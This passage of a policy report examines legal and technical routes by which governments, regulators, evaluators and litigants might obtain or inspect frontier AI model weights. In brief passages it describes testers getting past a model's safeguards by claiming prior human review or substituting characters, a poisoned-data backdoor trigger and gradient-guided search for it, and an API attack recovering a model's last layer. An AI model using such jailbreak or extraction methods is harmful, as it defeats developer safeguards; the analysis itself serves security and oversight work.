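The Pentagon also had little need to ask for the weights, because its contractors already had copies of Claude Gov on classified networks. Anthropic had no technical means of limiting their use, so the Pentagon lacked only a license for the two prohibited uses. A single delivery of weights would also have left it dependent on Anthropic for new versions.

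### Whether a threat works without an order

Baker points out that the government can sometimes get its way without using a power, just because it might have that power. Rozenshtein applied this to Hegseth, who didn't need to win in court if the threat alone made Anthropic give in. A company that receives such a threat has to consider criminal penalties, an uncertain lawsuit, and competitors ready to replace it.

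Anthropic's refusal is evidence against this argument, since it came within two days even though the company stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before Hegseth's ultimatum, and xAI had accepted them for classified work, though these companies may simply have wanted the contracts. Still, we would expect to hear mostly about threats that fail, because a developer that gives in quietly has no reason to sue.

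Hegseth also weakened his threat to use the Defense Production Act by making a second threat that contradicted it. An official who made only the first threat would be more believable. That official could also add pressure through export controls, as the June order against Fable and Mythos showed.

A developer has more reason to resist handing over weights than to resist new contract terms, which it can renegotiate later. But it might accept a compromise, such as installing another copy at a contractor's site under its usual license. The government would then get a copy without issuing an order, and outsiders would see only an ordinary sale.

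## Data-access laws served on whoever holds the copy

Investigators can often get a company's stored files from its cloud host without approaching the company. If the laws that allow this cover model weights, a government could obtain a developer's weights from its host and forbid the host to tell the developer. Unlike the Defense Production Act, these laws exist to gather evidence and intelligence, not to supply the government with products. There is no public record of any government using them to obtain a developer's weights.

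### The Stored Communications Act and the CLOUD Act

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what communication and storage companies may reveal about their customers and sets out when they must give that information to the government. It applies to email providers and similar services, and to any "remote computing service", which the U.S. Code defines as computer storage or processing offered to the public. Cloud companies generally count as remote computing services.

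The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lets investigators with a warrant obtain the contents of a customer's communications from such a service without notifying the customer. To issue the warrant, a judge must find probable cause that the communications contain evidence of a crime. For records about the customer, such as connection logs, investigators need only a court order based on specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to an investigation. The statute also lets investigators subpoena some contents if the customer is notified, but large providers now generally insist on a warrant.

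Investigators can also tell a host to preserve evidence for 90 days, and then for 90 more, before any judge has approved a demand for it. A host that did this by duplicating a developer's files would create another copy of the weights, and the Act does not require anyone to tell the developer. The developer cannot sue a host for complying with a valid order.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute that began when Microsoft refused to hand over emails it kept in Ireland. The Act requires a provider to disclose covered data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. According to Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, this requirement can reach data held by US companies' foreign subsidiaries and by foreign providers with enough business in the United States. According to BSIA (2026), a report from a Canadian school of international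 affairs, the French Senate asked a Microsoft executive in June 2025 to guarantee under oath that French government data would never go to US authorities, and the executive could not.

### Whether weights are covered

No court has publicly decided whether a developer's weights, stored in its cloud account, are the kind of data a host must disclose under the Stored Communications Act. The answer depends on four parts of the text:

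- An "electronic communication" is a transfer of data, or "intelligence of any nature", by wire or a similar system.
- Its "contents" include information about its "substance, purport, or meaning".
- The host must hold the communication on the customer's behalf, after receiving it electronically from the customer or creating it by processing what the customer sent.
- The host must hold it solely to provide storage or processing to that customer, without permission to access the contents for other services.

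The argument for coverage is that a developer uploading its weights transfers data to the host, which stores the data for the developer. If the developer instead trains the model on the host's machines, the weights result from processing the code and training data that the developer uploaded, and the third condition also covers data produced that way.

Courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website's server as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though no second person is involved. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) uses this precedent to answer the objection that chatbot prompts aren't communications. A similar answer could be given to the objection that a developer copying files to its own account isn't communicating with anyone. The paper also points to a federal warrant that cited the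 Act in seeking a user's prompts from OpenAI, though the agent may have copied standard wording.

When weights are in the developer's own storage account, the argument that the law covers them is stronger than the argument that it doesn't. Congress chose a broad definition of communications, and in 1986 it was partly thinking of businesses that sent their data to outside companies for processing. Such data, a payroll table for example, is no more conversational than a set of weights. Prosecutors also use these warrants for ordinary files in cloud drives. The opposing argument is that billions of numbers in a file have no "meaning" in the ordinary sense, and that the word "communication" hardly limits the law if it includes every file that crosses a network. Prompts are easier to call communications than weights, because a user sends them to get an answer.

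It is much weaker when the host can use the weights itself. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), the California Court of Appeal held that social media companies fell outside the Act because they could access and use customers' information for their own business. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models might put its copies outside the Act for the same reason. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon uses Anthropic's weights to answer requests from Amazon's own customers, which is hard to describe as solely storing or processing data for Anthropic. A data center that serves only one developer might also fall outside the Act because it doesn't offer its services to the public.

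Pell and Salgado (2024) argue in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* that the *Snap* ruling upsets decades of understanding about how the Act protects users. The California Supreme Court agreed in September 2024 to review the ruling, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*.

Prosecutors could also argue that weights are "other information pertaining to" a customer, which the Act lists alongside records. They could then use the weaker court order. But it would be odd if a developer's most valuable secret had less protection than one user's chat, and courts usually apply the phrase to information about an account, not the files in it.

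A developer might prefer its weights to be covered, because the Act generally bars hosts from volunteering customers' contents to the government. If weights are not contents, the host's contract and trade secret law may be the main barriers to voluntary disclosure. Prosecutors could also try a grand jury subpoena, which needs no probable cause, or an ordinary warrant to search the servers. The developer could invoke the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, but *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) finds that courts have not settled how far it protects data stored in the cloud. Lu thinks a customer who encrypts the data has a better claim to protection.

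A warrant also has to serve a criminal investigation. If an engineer hid stolen weights in a personal cloud account, investigators could plausibly get a warrant for that copy as evidence, but an agency that only wanted to use the model could not. Even in a criminal investigation, under Justice Department guidance from 2017, prosecutors should seek a business's data from the business itself where this is practical and won't compromise the case.

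### Surveillance under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies collect intelligence on foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. A special court, whose rulings are usually classified, approved the general procedures for up to a year at a time. The agencies could then order communication companies to help.

Section 702 was automatically repealed on June 12, 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire. That lets collection continue until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Members of both parties want to restore the law before the new Congress begins, but as of November 18 they had not decided whether to put it in the annual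 defense bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a separate order for each target and probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

A 2024 amendment greatly expanded the range of companies that can receive these orders. Goitein (2026), in testimony on the law, called the result "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations". The definition in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government* now includes service providers with access to equipment that may transmit or store communications. It exempts homes, hotels and restaurants, among others, but not data centers.

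Under Section 702, agencies may not target US companies, or target a foreigner as a pretext for spying on a particular person in the United States. These limits protect a US developer, but not a foreign developer that keeps its weights with a US cloud company. However, agencies select targets by identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers, which suits collecting messages better than copying terabytes of weights. No published ruling settles whether stored weights count as communications under Section 702, though a classified ruling could exist.

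### Chinese and British powers

China's laws cover weights more clearly, because the Data Security Law of 2021 defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. Under Article 35, organizations must cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must complete "strict approval procedures", but the article doesn't require a court to approve the demand.

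The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work "in accordance with law" and keep its secrets. Lawyers for the telecom company Huawei argued in 2018 that Chinese law did not oblige it to plant backdoors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters less than whether a company could realistically refuse. His point is particularly strong for weights, because copying a stored file is much closer to ordinary cooperation than redesigning equipment is. The duty might also reach a Chinese cloud company's data centers in other countries.

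Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 avoids much of the American uncertainty by defining a communication to include "data of any description". An *equipment interference warrant* lets an agency get into computers to obtain communications or other information. Telecommunications operators, which include many cloud companies, may have to help if the steps are reasonably practicable. Intelligence agencies normally need approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. A *technical capability notice* can require an operator to maintain the ability to remove encryption it applied.

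| Law | Who can receive an order | For what | Who reviews it | Can it be secret from the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act, with the CLOUD Act | Communication and cloud companies under US jurisdiction | Customers' communications and records; weights untested | A judge, for a warrant | Yes; a court can also forbid the host to tell the developer |
| Section 702, under remaining orders | Communication companies and others with access to their equipment | Intelligence on foreigners abroad; weights untested | A special court reviews procedures, not each target | Yes |
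| China's National Intelligence Law | Organizations and citizens | Support for intelligence work, probably including weights | Intelligence agencies, internally | Yes |
| China's Data Security Law | Organizations and individuals with the data | Any data needed for security or criminal investigations | The agencies, under state approval rules | Yes; it requires no notice, and secrecy laws may forbid it |
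| UK Investigatory Powers Act | Telecommunications operators, including many cloud companies | Communications and other information, probably including weights | Normally a minister and a judicial commissioner | Yes; unauthorized disclosure can be a crime |

No demand for model weights under these laws is publicly known. The closest documented cases are two warrants for chatbot prompts, which federal investigators served on OpenAI and xAI, according to Pfefferkorn. Both warrants went to the developer rather than a cloud company, and both sought information about users. The lack of known demands for weights is weak evidence that none exists, because a host that received a Chinese, British or Section 702 order would normally have to keep it secret. It is slightly better evidence about US criminal warrants, which often become public after an investigation ends.

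### Two governments and one copy

Suppose a US developer keeps a copy of its weights in a Manchester data center run by a British company that also does business in New York. US prosecutors investigating a leak serve a warrant on the company. A British intelligence agency suspects that hostile hackers are using the model and serves an equipment interference warrant on the same company.

If the British company holds the encryption keys, it can give both governments readable weights. Its New York business may put it under US jurisdiction, and the CLOUD Act would then apply even though the files are in Manchester. Both governments can require secrecy, so the developer might not know that either has a copy. The company might not even be allowed to tell the US court about the British warrant.

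If the developer holds the keys and uses confidential computing, the British company can hand over only encrypted files. Either government then has to approach the developer, which can contest the demand. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* argues more generally that the same legal power can produce very different results depending on how the cloud is built.

Both governments can still make legal demands of a developer that holds the keys. US prosecutors can serve a warrant at its headquarters. Britain can issue notices to foreign companies that serve people in Britain, and a separate law from 2000 lets authorities demand keys from people who have them. After Britain reportedly ordered Apple in 2025 to provide access to encrypted backups, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British users. A developer in a similar position could withhold the keys and close its Manchester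 deployment, but the government would keep any readable copy it already had.

A notice clause would require the British company to tell the developer about government demands unless the law forbids it. That helps with an ordinary subpoena, or a US warrant without a secrecy order, because the developer may have time to go to court. A stronger clause would also require the company to direct officials to the developer, challenge secrecy orders where it can, and report a demand once it is free to do so. Late notice can't retrieve the weights, but the developer learns that another copy exists. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) propose adding user notice to the US law itself.

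The British company probably cannot use the CLOUD Act's own procedure for conflicts between countries' laws. The procedure gives a host 14 days to challenge a demand that risks making it break the law of a country that has a qualifying agreement with the United States, as Britain does. But the customer must be neither a US person nor a US resident, and a developer incorporated in the United States is a US person. The host could still ask the court to consider British law under older principles of *comity*, or respect for other countries' laws, which the CLOUD Act preserved. It would need to identify a British law that forbids the disclosure, since a promise to the developer would not be enough.

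The conflict would be much sharper if the data center were in Shanghai. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law prohibits organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement without official permission. Serious violations can bring fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The host could cite this ban in a US court, but US judges have often ordered companies to produce evidence despite foreign bans. Chinese authorities could also demand the weights, and the host would have little chance of refusing. Only developer-held keys and secure hardware would then keep the files unreadable.

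## Regulators, evaluators and courts that inspect model internals

A government that uses a data-access law may get the weights from a host without the developer knowing. Regulators, safety evaluators and opponents in a lawsuit usually go to the developer itself. They want to learn about the model rather than run it for their own purposes. Whether they need a copy of the weights depends on what they are trying to find out.

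### Three levels of access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use three levels of access, which they take from Charnock and colleagues. With *black-box* access, an evaluator sends requests and reads the answers, much as a customer does. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token, and sometimes the ability to fine-tune the model. *White-box* access covers everything:

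- the weights
- the activations, which are the numbers that pass between layers while the model handles a request
- the gradients, which show how a small change in each weight or input would change the result
- the training data and the developer's internal records

These access levels do not determine whether the evaluator receives a copy of the weights, because even white-box access can mean supervised inspection on the developer's machines.

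### Which risks come with which access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense research institute. They consulted 39 experts, partly through three workshops in late 2025, and produced a matrix that rates the risks of each form of access. A "high" rating means the access is a primary mechanism for an attack that would otherwise be much harder, and a "medium" rating means it helps the attack. The table shows part of the matrix.

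| Form of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Seeing training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High | Not applicable |
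| Reaching the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate requests a medium theft risk because they count distillation as theft. They consider the ability to change internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, since an evaluator, or someone using an evaluator's password, could plant a hidden behavior that affects every later user.

To prevent theft, they propose sealed hardware for any access to weights, working environments that block file exports, logs of each session, and screening of the evaluator's staff. They also propose passwords and keys that expire automatically, so that access doesn't outlast its purpose. The developer is responsible for all the technical measures and shares responsibility for most of the procedural and contractual ones with evaluators. They rate the risk of tampering high but list no controls for it. The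 simplest protection would be to let evaluators alter only a temporary copy of the weights on the developer's machines and have the developer delete that copy afterwards.

The matrix is less useful for deciding whether to deliver a copy, because one rating covers everyone who reads internals. An evaluator who sees a few activations through an interface could steal very little, but gets the same "high" rating for theft as one who can open the weight files and steal the whole model. The matrix also has no obvious place for a recipient who deliberately passes a copy on. Hurel and colleagues classify the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure, which they define as unintentional, but someone with a download link from Meta chose to post that model.

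Google funded the project, and developers have reasons to prefer narrow access, but Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions. They call their ratings indicative. They also left out access by regulators and law enforcement, so applying the matrix to governments is an extrapolation. The technical risks should be similar, but a developer can't screen a regulator's staff or end a regulator's contract.

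### Why some tests need internals

When a model refuses every request for help with a biological weapon, an evaluator with black-box access can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or has only been trained to refuse. An evaluator with permission to fine-tune can train a temporary copy to comply and then test that copy. If the copy gives expert answers, the original already had the ability, and anyone who obtained the weights could recover it in the same way.

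Hidden triggers are even harder to find. Suppose someone tampered with the training data so that the model writes sabotaged code whenever a prompt contains a certain three-token phrase. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible phrases, and an evaluator who tried a million per second would need about 32 years to try them all. Random guessing will therefore almost certainly fail. Gradients show which changes to a phrase make sabotage more likely, so an evaluator can use them to direct the search, though this can also fail.

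Hurel and colleagues also cite research by Stephen Casper and others, who argue that evaluators limited to black-box access may misidentify why a model gave an answer, and that the inputs these evaluators choose bias their results. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for audits of developers. Auditors at the lower levels mostly rely on what the company gives them, while those at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible.

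The case for deeper access is much weaker when testing whether a model's safeguards hold. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that US government testers got past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters. Anyone could try such tricks through ordinary requests. Even tests that need internals can run on the developer's machines.

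### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly empowers the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, including closed ones. The Commission may do so if the developer's documents have not settled whether a model complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

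Before requesting access, the Commission's AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. In a request, the Commission has to give the legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. It can appoint independent experts to inspect the model. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

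Article 92 doesn't mention weights. The Act's exemption for open models does refer to "parameters, including the weights", so lawmakers could have named them in Article 92 too. But Article 92's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is open-ended, and an evaluator probably couldn't study a model's internals without some access to its weights. The most natural reading is that the Commission can demand white-box access on the developer's machines. It would have more trouble justifying a demand for a copy of the weights, because Article 78 limits authorities to requesting data that is strictly necessary.

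Article 78 also requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, to take "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures", and to delete data once they no longer need it. These duties would also apply to a copy of the weights, but the Article sets no technical standard. RAND's security levels distinguish a system that can stop amateurs from one that can stop a foreign intelligence service, and either might pass as "adequate" until someone tests it.

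The Commission could begin enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026. In the four months since, no request under Article 92 appears to have become public, and there is no sign that the Commission has received any weights. This is weak evidence about what it will do later, since it would normally start by requesting documents and talking to the provider.

Developers may also give access before the Commission asks. Those that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promised independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as quoted by Hurel and colleagues, including access to internal components where appropriate. The code doesn't define "sufficient". If Commerce repeated its June order against Fable and Mythos, an American developer would need a US license to give the Commission's experts the access that EU law requires.

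### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US government relies mainly on agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for dangers to national security. In May 2026 it announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give it access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements and had recently renegotiated them. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld.

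Nothing public shows that CAISI has received weights. SecureWorld's article says developers sometimes "hand over" versions with reduced safeguards, but they could do this through a private API just as easily as by delivering files. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as giving the government "access to major new models" before and after release. If CAISI did hold copies, the versions with reduced safeguards would be the worst ones to lose, because a thief wouldn't have to train away the refusals.

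President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 added a separate process led by security agencies. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works like this:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
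3. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get early access.

The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. The order calls for safeguards for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and safeguards against insider threats. It also rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing. It does not mention weights or define "access".

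The classified benchmark makes a transfer of weights more likely here than under the CAISI agreements. NSA staff would reveal the classified test questions to the developer if they sent them to an ordinary commercial API. They could instead use a server run by the developer's cleared employees, or install a copy of the model on a classified network. Developers already supply finished products to such networks, but this would be a model that even the developer's closest partners had not yet received.

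The agencies completed the voluntary framework in August. The White House had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September, and it was still unpublished in mid-October. De Mooy argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (2026) that the government could keep its test methods classified and still publish the thresholds, deadlines and grounds for appeal. De Mooy also reports that roughly 100 organizations had early access, with no public criteria for choosing them. Because the framework is unpublished, the public cannot tell whether it lets an agency keep a copy of a model, or what happens to that copy after day 30.

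The order is formally voluntary, but Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. Commerce used export controls against Anthropic ten days after the order, and a developer that saw this might hesitate to refuse access.

The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA, and criminals soon built one of them into WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers around the world. The NSA is very good at security and had strong reasons to protect those tools, so one can argue for keeping weights out of government hands during a 30-day test without assuming that officials are careless.

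In September the White House added another executive order and an industry accord. The vice president said they showed that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The administration's task force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Auditors may need less access to the model than evaluators do, but they are another group of outsiders who learn how the developer protects it.

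### Government evaluators inside companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act) on November 19, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the bill's later discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Two competing bills would leave the testing to independent organizations. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, Hashim and colleagues note, and the bill has one Republican sponsor, so it may never become law in this form.

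The weights would probably stay with the developer, because evaluators working at its offices have no obvious need for a copy elsewhere. The risk would come from adding insiders. These evaluators would have access for years, probably to unreleased models, and the developer could not choose or dismiss them.

US regulators have long kept examiners at the largest banks. In 2015 a former examiner for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who had moved to Goldman Sachs, pleaded guilty to taking confidential regulatory documents with the help of a friend still at the Fed. An AI evaluator could similarly move to a rival developer and bring knowledge of the methods of the developer they evaluated, without copying any weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes cooling-off periods for auditors who move between auditing and the industry in either direction, and the same rule would make sense for government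 evaluators.

### Discovery and protective orders

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, a process called *discovery*. Under the federal rules, the evidence must be relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. A party can ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic files in the other side's possession, custody or control. The rules don't exempt model weights, and trade secrets aren't automatically protected from discovery.

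A judge can issue a *protective order*, which limits who sees the evidence and how. The federal court in Northern California, where many AI developers are based, has a model order for highly sensitive technology. It puts source code on a secured computer with no internet or network connection, in a secured room. The other side's experts can read the code but not copy it to a device, and can request printouts only of limited portions. The party disclosing the code may watch them to make sure they don't copy it. Before an outside expert sees anything, the disclosing party gets the expert's name and work history and can object.

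Courts have used similar arrangements for AI training data. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed to inspect its training data at the company's San Francisco office, on a secured computer without internet access. Their representatives could take notes but could not bring in phones or copy the data.

In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, OpenAI gave the newspapers' experts two virtual machines on which to search its training data. On November 14, 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the experts' programs and search results from one of them. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, so the experts couldn't reliably use it to show where the newspapers' articles had been used to build the models. The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to think OpenAI did this on purpose. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the newspapers had requested.

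The newspapers also wanted to test the models themselves through the API. OpenAI offered $15,000 worth of requests, while the newspapers estimated that they needed about $800,000 worth. The two sides were negotiating over black-box access, in which the weights stay at OpenAI.

Later in the same case, in November 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed to search the conversations itself and produce only the relevant ones. Wang thought that removing those details and relying on the protective order would protect users well enough, and the district judge upheld her order in January 2026. A developer therefore can't assume that a court will accept supervised inspection instead of a copy.

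No public order appears to have required the developer of a closed frontier model to deliver its weights to an opponent. In copyright cases there is usually an easier way to get the evidence. Suppose an expert wants to know whether a model has memorized a 50-token passage from a newspaper article. The chance that the model reproduces the passage after a given opening is the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct token:

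P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If every token has a probability of 0.99, P is about 61%, and a few requests will reveal the memorization. If every token has a probability of 0.9, P is only about 0.5%, and the expert would need roughly 200 attempts on average to see the passage once. But an expert who can see the probabilities can calculate P after one pass through the text. Grey-box access is enough for this test, as long as the developer turns off filters that block copied text.

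Weights would matter more in a lawsuit over stolen weights. Suppose one developer accuses another of taking its model, fine-tuning it, and selling it under a new name. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the two sets wouldn't match exactly, but they would probably be much more alike than those of two models trained separately. Checking this requires both sets. A court could appoint a neutral expert to compare them on an isolated machine and report only the result, so that neither company saw the other's weights.

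If the expert also needed to run the models, that machine would have to be far more powerful than the computer in an ordinary source-code room. Few law firms have a server that can run a frontier model, so if a court ordered delivery, the weights would probably go to a cloud company chosen by the opponent, which would become another host.

If weights count as the contents of a communication under the Stored Communications Act, a litigant probably couldn't get them from the developer's existing host, because courts have generally held that civil subpoenas can't compel a provider to disclose contents. The litigant would have to demand the files from the developer, which could then object. In civil lawsuits, the developer is therefore better off if the Act covers its weights.

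Protective orders can fail. During Apple's patent dispute with Samsung, Samsung's outside lawyers circulated an expert report without fully removing the terms of Apple's confidential license with Nokia, and dozens of Samsung employees could read them. The court made the law firm pay Apple's and Nokia's costs. A report couldn't accidentally include terabytes of weights this way, but it could easily reveal details of a model's architecture. Evidence filed with a court also depends on the court's own security, and hackers breached the federal courts' electronic filing system in 2020 and attacked it again in 2025. A judge has little reason to let anyone file weights when a report on them would be enough.

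### Whether remote tools remove the conflict

Letting evaluators study internals through an interface or in a room at the developer's offices nearly removes the conflict between testing a model thoroughly and preventing theft of the whole model. Suppose an interface lets an evaluator take out at most one gigabyte of results per day. Copying 1.4 terabytes, the approximate size of Kimi K3, would take 1,400 days, or almost four years, even if every byte were stolen weights. In the 30 days of the executive order, the evaluator could get about 2% of the model.

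Small pieces can still leak. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Nicholas Carlini and others, who recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models through the public API for less than $20. In outline, the attack works because of how a model produces its answers:

1. The last layer multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers by a matrix of weights and gets one score for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary. *V* is much larger than *d*.
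2. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same *d* columns of the matrix.
3. An attacker who collects more than *d* lists can work out how many independent columns there are, which reveals *d*, the width of the model.
4. Standard algebra then recovers the matrix, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

If *V* is 100,000 and *d* is 12,288, that matrix has about 1.2 billion weights, or roughly 0.1% of a model with a trillion parameters. The thief would learn something about the architecture but could not run the model. An evaluator who can see scores and activations throughout the model might learn considerably more, so limiting the amount of data is useful even when nobody can download the files.

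Remote tools still leave the developer in control of the inspection. The developer could supply a slightly different model from the one it sells. It can see which tests the evaluator runs and train the next version to pass them. It can also destroy an evaluator's work by accident, as the newspapers found with their virtual machine. An evaluator with its own copy would avoid the last two problems, but the copy might still be of the wrong model.

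Part of this is easy to solve. The developer could publish a *hash* of the weights, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one number does. Sealed hardware could then prove to the evaluator that the model under test has the same hash as the one serving customers. This would show that the two models match without revealing their weights.

Keeping the evaluator's tests secret is harder. Evaluators sometimes need to write new software that works directly on the weights. Such software could also secretly copy the weights out, so the developer will want to read it first, but reading it reveals the test. In principle, a sealed machine could run the evaluator's software on the developer's weights, keep both secret, and release only a short result. The evaluator then couldn't freely investigate strange results, which is often how researchers discover things they weren't looking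 for.

On-site work is better suited to that kind of exploration. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive information to only part of an audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Evaluators could follow up a surprising result the same afternoon without the files leaving the premises. But travel and supervision are expensive, and a small evaluation group can't station its best people at five developers at once. Evaluators will therefore probably run most routine tests remotely and visit developers for the rest.

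That leaves few good reasons to deliver a copy. The best reason is a classified test that can't run on the developer's machines, but even then the developer could send cleared staff to operate the model, as OpenAI says it does for the Pentagon. A regulator that suspects a developer of cheating has a stronger case for a copy than one doing routine checks, because it can't rely on that developer to run the inspection. It could still seize the server and have a neutral expert examine it in place before anyone sent terabytes of weights to the government.

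## Security duties passed by contract to other holders of weights

A developer's security rules apply to weights on another company's machines only if that company has agreed to follow them. The usual legal tool is a *flow-down clause*, a contract term that requires a company to meet security duties and to impose them on its own suppliers. The US military has used such clauses for years to protect sensitive but unclassified information, and its experience is the best evidence of how well they work.

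### How the Pentagon passes duties down

The Pentagon's main clause for passing security duties to contractors is 252.204-7012 of DFARS, its supplement to the federal procurement rules. The clause protects "covered defense information", such as technical drawings for a weapon. It goes into all defense contracts except those solely for off-the-shelf items, according to *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a page from the defense industry group ND-ISAC. A contractor with covered information must meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard whose second revision has 110 requirements on matters such as passwords, access logs and staff screening. The contractor must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days.

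Suppose the Pentagon hires a company to build a drone, and that company needs a machine shop to make the wings:

1. The Pentagon puts the clause in its contract with the drone company, the *prime contractor*.
2. The machine shop will need the wing drawings, so the drone company must put the same clause in the shop's contract. The shop is now a *subcontractor* with the same duties.
3. The clause includes the instruction to pass it on. If the shop sends the drawings to a coating company, it must bind that company too.
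4. If hackers break into the coating company, it reports the incident to the Pentagon and gives the report number to the shop, which passes it up to the drone company.

Companies often pass contract duties on to suppliers by reusing the government's text and changing the names. In purchase terms for a military sealift contract, Crowley (2024), a shipping company, tells its suppliers to read "Buyer" wherever a listed clause has "Government". The government has no contract of its own with these suppliers, but the terms give it the same rights and remedies against them as Crowley has. A developer could ask for the same rights against its host's subcontractors.

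The military's rules also cover commercial services, which include most cloud hosting. Under *252.244-7000 Subcontracts for Commercial Products or Commercial Services* (2023), a contractor normally doesn't have to pass a DFARS clause to commercial suppliers unless the clause itself requires it. The clause on covered information does, and the sample wording in Law Insider's *Common use of DFARS Clauses Clause in Contracts* extends it to subcontracts for commercial items. A contractor that stores covered information with a cloud company must also ensure that the cloud meets the federal FedRAMP Moderate security baseline or an equivalent.

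Little of this protects commercial model weights today. The clause normally wouldn't apply to the weights of a model trained for the general market, because the developer isn't handling information that the Pentagon supplied or paid it to produce.

### How well contractors comply

Contractors score themselves against the 110 requirements. Scores range from −203 to 110, because missing an important requirement subtracts several points. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors commissioned by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services and so benefits from bad results, 87% had scores below 70. A federal fraud case shows how wrong a self-assessment can be. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself 104 in January 2021. A consultant it hired put the score at −142 in July 2022, but the company didn't correct its official score until June 2023, after the government had sent it a subpoena.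 MORSECORP had also let an outside company host its email without ensuring that the host met the cloud baseline, so it had failed to pass on its security duty. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

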